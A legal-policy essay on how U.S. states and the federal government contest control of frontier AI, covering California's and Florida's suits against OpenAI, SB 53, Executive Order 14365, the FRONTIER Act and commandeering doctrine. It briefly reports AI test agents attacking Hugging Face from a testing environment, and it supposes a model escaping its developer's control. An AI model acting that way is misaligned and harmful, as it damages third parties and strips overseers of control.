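OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint of selective treatment has some merit, though Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks,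 Safety Failures*). No court had ruled on either claim when the November reports appeared.

### Why an injunction matters more than a fine

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he proves. In August 2026, the Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running above $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $110 million a day, or $1,270 a second.

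| Possible penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation by one defendant in Bonta's suit | $2,500 | 2 seconds |
| 80 violations by each of the two named defendants | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| One violation of SB 53, at the maximum | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| 75,000 violations by each of the two named defendants | $375 million | 3.4 days |

The last row uses the number of violations from a New Mexico case against Meta. The jury there found 75,000 violations, and at the state's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty was $375 million, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* in Tom's Hardware. How a court counts violations therefore matters more than the amount for each one. The maximum penalty in California would be $2.5 billion per defendant if a judge counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation,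 but trivial if the judge counted incidents.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would hurt a smaller company somewhat more. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Even that may be less than the cost of delaying a product to finish a safety assessment.

An injunction doesn't have this weakness because a company can't pay a penalty and continue the prohibited conduct. If OpenAI broke a court's order to keep its test agents off the internet, the judge could hold it in contempt and increase the sanctions until it complied. An order that cost OpenAI 1 percent of a year's revenue in delay and extra work would match the penalties for 160,000 violations by one defendant. In New Mexico, the judge's order to abate the public nuisance was worth $567 million, more than the jury's penalty.

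Unlike a fine, an injunction can also delay the federal government's access to a model. If a judge stops OpenAI from testing a new model until it has better containment, federal agencies have to wait for the model along with everyone else.

SB 53 does not expressly allow the attorney general to seek an injunction against a developer that ignores its own safety framework. Bonta might argue that a violation of SB 53 is also an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. If courts agreed, they could issue injunctions as well as impose SB 53's modest fines. But the argument would be open to challenge because the legislature chose a specific penalty and could have added injunctions if it wanted them.

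### The terms for OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta and Jennings had already obtained changes inside OpenAI without a trial. In October 2025 they allowed it to restructure its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Bonta signed a binding agreement under which an internal committee reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Jennings wrote in a statement of no objection that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a model's release, and that the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

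These terms go further than SB 53, which leaves decisions about releases to the company's management. If a president pressed OpenAI to release a model that the committee thought dangerous, the committee could refuse. If management overrode it, the attorneys general could try to enforce the terms in court. This would be a real obstacle to a president who could use only informal pressure.

But the committee's members come from the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and a president can pressure directors as well as managers. The terms also concern safety and security, so a model that worked as a federal agency intended might pass a safety review even if the agency meant to use it for political surveillance. The terms apply only to OpenAI, since few large AI companies need state approval to reorganize a charity.

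EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, thinks the deal was inadequate from the start. In May 2026 it asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Two months later the agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment. Because the attack happened before the model's release, the power to halt a release was little help.

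### New York, Florida and the other states

A law like SB 53 is harder to avoid when a second large state has a similar one. New York's legislature passed such a law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and MultiState suggested that the overlap could help both states defend their rules against claims of federal preemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to her announcement, large developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A developer that already follows California's rules may have little reason to fight New York's, except over the shorter deadline.

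Neither law would be much use if officials couldn't tell whether a company's reports were accurate. California legislators have considered using private auditors to help with this. SB 813, as debated in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. That year's version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency. Such auditors could tell a state whether a company had quietly changed a model at a president's request, if their contracts gave them enough access to see the change.

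Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

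OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depended on federal rules about children's privacy, although Florida had pleaded only state law. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The case spent about ten weeks in federal court, a long time when a new AI model may arrive every few months.

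Uthmeier went further on 28 September, asking the state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and to stop it offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports his argument that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, because the state's trade practices law expressly allows injunctions. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* described the motion.

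The requested ban on development is remarkable because OpenAI does much of that work in California. A judge in a rural Florida county would set conditions for research across the country and affect customers in every state. This is an acute case of the minority-rule problem, and a higher court might well narrow such an order to what OpenAI sells in Florida.

Other states have also acted against OpenAI. Iowa's Republican attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A bipartisan group of eight states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, Reuters reports. Republican-led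 states have therefore acted against an AI company, although the partisan divide kept them out of the 2025 suits against the administration. Their actions do not show that they would resist a president of their own party who wanted to use the company's models.

### When a rule for a company restrains a president

None of these laws or suits gives a state authority over the president. Whether they restrain him depends on what the government still needs from the company. If an agency rents access to a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, and a state court orders OpenAI to suspend that model until it has better monitoring, the agency may lose the service too. If the agency has its own copy on classified computers, the order might delay the next version, but the agency could keep using the copy it has, and the state could not stop it.

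A president can also change suppliers. If California restricts OpenAI alone, a federal agency can buy from a competitor, possibly one more willing to do what the president wants. Rules that cover every large developer leave the president fewer alternatives. They are also more likely to survive a court challenge than rules that single out federal contractors.

Information can restrain a president even when a state has no power to stop him. An employee on an AI company's safety team might report to Bonta that federal officials had asked the company to remove controls from a dangerous model. SB 53 would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe her information showed a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. Bonta could then investigate the company, and SB 53 would let him send the report to the governor and the legislature. If she reported a plan for lawful but troubling surveillance,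 SB 53 would probably not cover her, and she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

State regulation can also make a president stronger. A large AI company can itself act as a check on him by refusing a contract, suing, or telling the public what he has asked for. State fines and lawsuits weaken the company but not the federal government. They also give the company a reason to seek the president's protection. He can order federal lawyers to challenge state laws it dislikes, as Executive Order 14365 does, and could expect its cooperation in return.

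An attorney general allied with the president could even sue an AI company for refusing him. Consumer protection and nuisance laws are broad enough to support a plausible complaint against almost any large developer. The company might eventually win, but it would have to hand over documents and pay lawyers in the meantime. There is no sign that Uthmeier is doing this in Florida, but the breadth that made these laws useful to Bonta would also make them useful to an attorney general with a different purpose.

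State law can help a company that wants to resist, however. An executive who is afraid to defy the president may find it easier to say that a California court has forbidden his request than to say that she disapproves of it. This works only if the law prohibits something the president is asking for. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and it yields to federal contracts, so it gives a reluctant company few grounds for refusing. A court order requiring secure testing, or the safety committee's power to halt a release, would be more useful.

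### The threat to leave

An AI company that dislikes California's rules can threaten to move, and the state has a lot to lose. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

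Moving its headquarters out of California would free a company from some of the state's authority. California courts could no longer hear claims against it that had no connection with the state, and California labor law would stop protecting employees who moved away. The state would also lose tax revenue. But SB 53's definitions depend on computing power and revenue, so a developer in Texas that sold its models to Californians would still meet them. The developer could argue that California was regulating conduct beyond its borders, which would be harder to argue if it were based in San Francisco.

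To escape these states' power completely, a company would have to stop selling to customers in California and New York. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move, and those who preferred to stay could work for a nearby competitor. OpenAI has also committed to remain in California, according to Bonta, who announced the terms of its restructuring in October 2025.

The threat of companies leaving probably affects legislators more than prosecutors. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty by nine-tenths before passing it, though the Assembly's analysis does not attribute the cut to that threat. Bonta sued one of the two companies behind the surplus a few months after the August report. He does not have to balance the state budget. A governor, who does, might be slower to confront a laboratory that had federal support and an offer from another state.

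## Attempts by the executive to set aside state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14365, beginning an effort to set aside state AI laws such as California's. Success would free every developer from those laws at once. The order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on whether agencies and courts give its instructions legal force, or whether states back down first.

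### The order's instructions and their results

In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gives three reasons for acting: fifty different state regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups; some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate conduct outside the state. He asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and assigns tasks to four federal bodies in the meantime.

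| Body | Task | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Announced on 9 January; merged into a broader task force in the autumn |
| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unclear whether it published one |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws on what AI models produce | 11 March 2026 | A proposal on 1 July; still not final in mid-September |
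| Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws | 90 days after Commerce names the laws | Cannot fall due until Commerce acts |

Commerce's evaluation would have no legal force of its own, but the FCC's deadline starts running when Commerce publishes it, and the order uses its list of laws to decide which states lose some federal broadband money. A company that wanted the FCC to act couldn't sue over a missed deadline, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

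### What the task force has done

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August it also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view of someone else's case.

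Neither case concerned the safety of frontier models. Three states regulate that directly: California through SB 53, New York through the RAISE Act and Illinois through SB 315. The department does not appear to have sued over any of these laws by December 2026.

Weak legal theories may explain some of this restraint, but the administration's view of AI risk had also changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. For months before that, Bullock writes, the White House had dismissed national security concerns about AI and mostly engaged with the issue by trying to preempt state safety laws.

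Attorney General Todd Blanche then merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force by a memorandum of 13 October. The new group took over the older one's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Trump's order had called for a unit whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws, but the new one coordinates the department's criminal and civil work on AI, with a focus on foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraud. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions for it, one of which includes the earlier group's work. The department could still sue a state, but its lawyers now have many other duties.

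### Preemption by federal rules that already exist

The order directs the department to argue that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. But no federal rule specifies which safety documents a frontier developer must publish, so a company can comply with SB 53 without breaking federal law. The department could argue instead that SB 53 obstructs a federal objective. That objective would have to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it, but the policy of "global AI dominance" through light regulation comes from the president.

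The government's best precedent is probably *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The president had negotiated an agreement with Germany that favored voluntary settlements. Five justices held that California's law interfered with this foreign policy, although the agreement did not expressly override state law. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, and frontier AI also affects foreign relations. If a president agreed with another country on how to handle reports of AI incidents, federal lawyers would certainly cite *Garamendi*. But Executive Order 14365 is not an international agreement, and the Supreme Court later confined cases like *Garamendi* to a narrow set of circumstances in *Medellin*.

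A more basic problem with an FCC standard is that Congress gave the agency authority over communication by wire and radio, and training an AI model is hard to describe as either. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, reasoning that an agency cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate.

### The FTC's theory about accuracy

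The FTC has authority over AI companies under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost every industry. In a July 2026 proposal, the commission argued that this section can preempt state AI laws. It reasoned that people who use an AI system expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers the system toward some ideological aim deceives them, and a state law that requires such steering requires deception. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a law that appears to do this and called it "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on the proposal.

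The concern is real. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults accurately but rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The lender might have to make the model less accurate to narrow the gap, and a customer promised the best available prediction wouldn't get it.

The option of disclosure weakens this argument. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving anyone by saying clearly and repeatedly that its system puts other objectives first. The lender could then adjust its model to satisfy Colorado's law and tell its customers so. If it can obey both laws, they do not directly conflict. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, also told the commission that it had not shown why complying with a state law would be deceptive at all.

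Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC framed the document as guidance, not as a rule. Guidance explains how an agency plans to use its powers but doesn't change anyone's legal duties. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar statement by the Food and Drug Administration, which had declared in the preamble to a regulation that its approval of drug labels preempted patients' claims under state law. The Court ruled this way partly because states had no chance to comment on the declaration. The FTC did ask for comments, which improves its position a little, but courts would still decide for themselves what Section 5 means.

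Even if the theory succeeded, it would not set aside SB 53, which doesn't require a model to change its answers. The proposal may be more useful to a president as a way for the FTC to act against companies. Mint's *Everyone should be deeply suspicious* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately directing its chatbot toward liberal views. The FTC could investigate such a company and would have to decide which answers were slanted. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that this would breach the First Amendment and that the statement's vagueness would make it easy to put improper pressure on developers. The policy could give the White House some influence over what chatbots tell people about politics, even if it set aside no state laws.

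### Commerce among the states

Courts have long inferred that Congress's power over interstate commerce limits the states even when Congress has not legislated. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, forbids most laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. Some companies hoped that it also forbade laws whose main effects fall in other states.

The Supreme Court removed much of that hope in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but the state produces hardly any, so the cost of changing farms fell almost entirely on other states. The producers argued that a law with such effects was nearly always invalid. All nine justices rejected that rule. They divided over an older test, under which a court can strike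 down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Most justices kept that test, and four would have let the producers try to meet it, but the producers lost.

SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats a developer in Texas like one in San Francisco, and writing a safety framework costs far less than rebuilding farms. A challenger could argue that a pork producer can keep separate herds for California, while an AI company has only one set of safety practices, so California's rule governs its work everywhere. That is fair, but SB 53 leaves the choice of safety practices to the company, and *Ross* suggests that large effects elsewhere are not enough to invalidate a neutral law.

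The Commerce Clause argument is stronger against a state that tries to directly control conduct in another state. The justices stressed that California was regulating only pork sold in California. If a judge granted Florida's request to restrict OpenAI's development of new models everywhere, OpenAI could make a much better argument against Florida than against SB 53.

### Speech and equal protection

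The First Amendment probably poses the greatest risk to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Trump's order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information. Courts usually allow a state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product, but they are more suspicious when a company has to give an opinion on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

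A developer could argue that SB 53 is similar, because the law makes it publish its views on whether its own product might help kill people. California could answer that the law concerns engineering and lets each company choose its methods. The duty to report incidents seems safer from this challenge than the duty to publish a framework, because a report that a model escaped its controls is a statement of fact, much like an airline's report of an engine failure.

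The Justice Department would also need a company willing to sue, because the right to free speech belongs to the developer, not the federal government. That may be one reason it has acted through xAI's cases. Anthropic would be an odd plaintiff because it supported SB 53.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits how states may treat people differently by race or sex. SB 53 makes no such distinctions, so the guarantee doesn't threaten it. Colorado's original act was more vulnerable to an equal protection challenge. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which included both deliberate discrimination and unlawful differences in a system's impact on protected groups. But it exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A challenger could argue that Colorado was pressing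 companies to take account of race and then excusing them when they did so for purposes the state favored.

Colorado had a reasonable defense. Widening a pool of applicants is different from choosing among them by race, and employers have faced federal liability for unequal impact since 1971. The Supreme Court has never held that such liability is unconstitutional, though Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Court would one day have to decide the question. The equal protection theory also has a practical advantage for the executive, because a federal statute lets the attorney general join private equal protection suits if he certifies that they are of general public importance.

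### How Colorado's law changed

Colorado's act was the first general state law on AI. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in 2024 while telling legislators he had "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The legislature later delayed the act's start to 30 June 2026. Trump's December 2025 order singled out the act.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on 24 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which concentrates on automated decisions with serious consequences for people, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. The original act never took effect, and no court decided whether it was constitutional. Its repeal also took away the target of xAI's suit. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a challenge to a repealed law normally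 ends as moot unless the plaintiff amends it to attack the new one.

The new law came five weeks after xAI's suit. The federal intervention probably helped people in Colorado who already wanted a narrower law, but it is unlikely to have produced the majority for one by itself. Polis had doubted the act from the day he signed it, and businesses had been pressing for changes. Colorado's legislative session ends in May, so legislators who wanted to change the act before it took effect had to do so that spring whether or not anyone sued.

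Trump succeeded in the sense that the Colorado law he had complained about is gone. A president doesn't need a court ruling if the threat of one is enough, and residents have lost the rights they would have had under the old act either way. But Colorado's decision to amend its own act sets no precedent, so it puts no legal pressure on California or New York. If a court had accepted one of the department's theories, lawyers could have used the ruling against other states.

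Colorado's concession did not end the dispute. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC's proposal suggests federal law may preempt even the narrower version of the state's law. A legislature considering a compromise with Washington may conclude that it would give up part of its law and still face a challenge to the rest.

The order has not deterred most states. Six months after it was issued, they were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes a trade association's finding that regulation continued to spread, with interest from both parties. Illinois enacted a frontier-safety law despite the order. But Utah's bill died after a White House letter, so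 threats do work in some places.

### The case for one national rule

The main complaint in Trump's order is the cost of complying with many laws. Safety is a better argument for national rules. If a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in several states, the engineers who understand it would be best able to stop it, but they would also have to explain the incident to regulators. California and New York define incidents differently and set different deadlines for reporting them. A single federal office could take one report, compare it with classified intelligence and warn every other laboratory that day, and no state can do all of that.

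States may also regulate too little. A catastrophe caused by a model trained in California would harm people everywhere, but the tax revenue from training it goes largely to California, so the state has a reason to accept risks that the country as a whole would refuse. The problem gets worse if other states offer lighter rules to attract developers. Congress represents people in every state, including those who bear the risk without receiving the revenue.

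Like the economic arguments, these support a law passed by Congress, but not the removal of state rules before one exists. The complaint about start-ups also has little to do with frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with very large revenues. Nor do the frontier laws conflict much with each other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer can probably write one framework for all of them and follow the shortest reporting deadline. The patchwork of state laws is a much greater burden for businesses that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, where the rules vary widely.

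### What Congress has tried

Congress can displace state AI laws, but under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) it must do so by regulating private parties, not by giving orders to state legislatures. The first serious attempt, a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, failed. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders, urged Congress to drop it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that attorneys general and legislators from both parties also objected, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a larger bill.

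That vote in July 2025 may also matter in court. When the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills, several justices noted that Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and had declined. States can make a similar argument against Trump's effort to set aside their AI laws. The analogy is imperfect, since the Senate rejected one broad moratorium and not every form of preemption.

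The White House returned to Congress in March 2026 with a framework for legislation. Trump's order barred his aides from proposing to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, the state's own use of AI, or data centers, though they could propose general changes to permitting. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

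Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter," according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* in the Washington Examiner. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three sponsors from each party.

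### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

The FRONTIER Act would set maximum requirements for AI developers on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in any of these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no expiry date for its preemption.

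The word "new" could lead to a dispute over whether the bill covers existing laws. The bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that it does. California could still argue that duties dating from 2025 are not new. The sponsors' summary would count against that argument, though courts rely on a statute's text before its sponsors' intentions.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would leave much state law in place, including laws of general application, laws on how businesses use AI, and protections for children. Bonta could therefore continue his suit against OpenAI, which relies on general laws. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers might also survive, since the bill's disclosure clause covers what a developer reveals, not what its employees do. The bill would remove the states' frontier rules but keep their rules on uses of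 AI, which differ more from state to state.

In exchange, developers nationwide would face stronger duties than California imposes. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors. A loss of control would count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt, which is not the case under SB 53. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Any state's attorney general could choose to receive the audit reports and sue over violations of the auditing rules, so enforcement power would extend well beyond the three states that now have frontier laws.

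But the federal executive could control those suits. Where possible, a state would have to notify the US attorney general before suing. If the attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause while the federal one continued. The state's case could resume if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision, but perhaps not if the Justice Department settled on easy terms. A president could use this procedure to protect a cooperative company from state suits.

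The officer in charge of the rules would also answer to the president, through the secretary of commerce. That officer could raise the coverage thresholds, but only to keep the law focused on developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. The ban on state rules covers AI developers of every size, while the main federal duties apply only above the thresholds. If the thresholds were raised, some companies would have no frontier-safety duties under either federal or state law.

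The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not review that first order unless a company brought a constitutional claim. A longer order would need a full finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of such a risk. If an official used another, the affected developer could sue, a suit that a state could not bring. This limits presidential power, but not if the president gives a different reason for acting or wants to obtain a model rather than stop it.

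In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to set minimum federal rules for AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The rules would include mandatory safety testing, incident reports with public findings, and safety oversight independent of commercial incentives. The group also asked Congress to prohibit preemption and to let state officials enforce both federal and state rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Because the letter asks for national rules, it is hard to dismiss as a defense of fifty separate state regimes.

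*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought Congress could combine it with other AI bills for a House vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a federal minimum through the House on their own, but they would need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and Trump could veto it. Trump would need Democratic votes to get a federal maximum.

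## Refusing to lend state officers and data, and the price in federal grants

Congress can replace a state's rules for AI companies with its own, but neither Congress nor the president can order the state's police to carry out a federal program. This anti-commandeering rule is probably states' strongest protection against a president who wants to use AI for domestic law enforcement. Its main weakness is that the federal government can still offer states money for their help or get it from someone else.

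### How the Supreme Court built the rule

In the early 1980s only three states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and they no longer wanted to take other states' waste. In 1985 Congress passed a law pressing the other states to make their own arrangements. Its harshest provision required any state that had not done so by 1996 to take ownership of the waste produced within its borders, or pay the producers for the harm its failure caused them. The Supreme Court struck down that provision by six votes to three in *New York v. United States* (1992). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that Congress could not order states either to own the waste or to regulate it as Congress wished, so it could not make them choose between the two. She also worried that voters would blame state officials for decisions made in Washington.

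Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that the states had negotiated this arrangement and asked Congress to enact it. New York had used other states' sites for years under the deal, then sued to escape its own obligations. O'Connor replied that state officials could not consent to an unconstitutional arrangement, because the division of power exists to protect individuals, not officials.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to individual officers. The Brady Act required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check handgun buyers' backgrounds until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, sued and won by five votes to four. Although the rule is the states' best defense against presidential demands, Justice Antonin Scalia justified it partly as a way to protect presidential power. He reasoned that the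 Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out federal law, and that Congress would weaken the president if it could hand that work to thousands of officers outside the president's control.

Justice John Paul Stevens argued for the dissenters that the country might need local officers in an emergency, for instance to vaccinate people or respond to terrorism. He also predicted that the ruling would push the federal government to expand its own bureaucracies, which could threaten the states more than borrowing their officers would. Software that can do analysts' work makes that prediction more worrying. Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, wrote that Germany, Switzerland and the European Union rely on their member governments to carry out central laws, and that people there see this as protecting local independence.

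*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a 1992 federal law that barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey had tried to repeal some of its bans on betting, and sports leagues argued that the repeal was a forbidden authorization. The Court held that ordering a legislature to keep a law is no different from ordering it to pass one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, did not defend that order but argued that the Court should have kept a separate part of the law, which stopped private people from running betting schemes under state law. Congress can usually regulate private people directly.

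### A federal ban on state AI laws

Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Murphy* explains how to tell preemption from commandeering. A federal law that displaces state law must rest on one of Congress's listed powers, and courts must be able to read it as regulating private parties. The airline deregulation statute says only that states may not enforce certain laws, but Alito treated it as giving airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes without state interference.

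If Congress forbade states to regulate AI for ten years and set no rules for AI companies, the states would argue that the law regulates only state legislatures. They could add that airlines, unlike AI developers under this law, remained under federal supervision after deregulation. Congress's lawyers would answer that the law gives developers a right to be free from state regulation. That answer will probably succeed if the statute bars states from enforcing their rules against companies. A statute that told legislatures not to pass AI bills, or to repeal existing ones, would be much easier to attack, so Congress may need little more than careful drafting to satisfy *Murphy*.

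The case does protect a state's decisions about its own staff. If a legislature forbids its police to use face recognition or to share driver photographs, a federal law canceling the ban would tell the state how to run its police without giving developers any rights.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier developers, avoids most of this problem because it places federal duties on the companies. It may also displace less state law than its first version would have. On 19 November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan called for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

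### Laws and demands that the rule may not cover

South Carolina used to sell personal information from its driver records. In 1994 Congress restricted such sales with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, and the state sued. The Supreme Court upheld the act unanimously in *Reno v. Condon* (2000). The act limited what owners of driver data could do with it but did not require South Carolina to regulate its residents. It applied both to the states that supplied the data and to the private companies that resold it. Congress could regulate the states' own AI systems in the same way. If it required every operator of a face recognition system to test for errors, a state police force would have to comply just as a shopping mall would.

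The law on demands for information is less settled. In *Printz*, Scalia declined to say whether federal laws that only require states to provide information were valid. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court let Congress require state courts to keep and send records about the placement of Native American children. But it relied on early laws that required similar paperwork from state courts, and that history doesn't obviously extend to a motor vehicle agency.

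AI makes the open question more important because "providing information" can mean anything from sending one driver's record, which takes a clerk a few minutes, to building a system that compares every license photograph with a federal watch list each night. A state that had to build such a system would be doing part of the federal investigation. *Printz* gives the state a good argument against that demand, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on anything like it. A federal agency might do better with a subpoena that any bank or employer would also have to answer, because such a demand resembles the evenhanded law in *Reno*.

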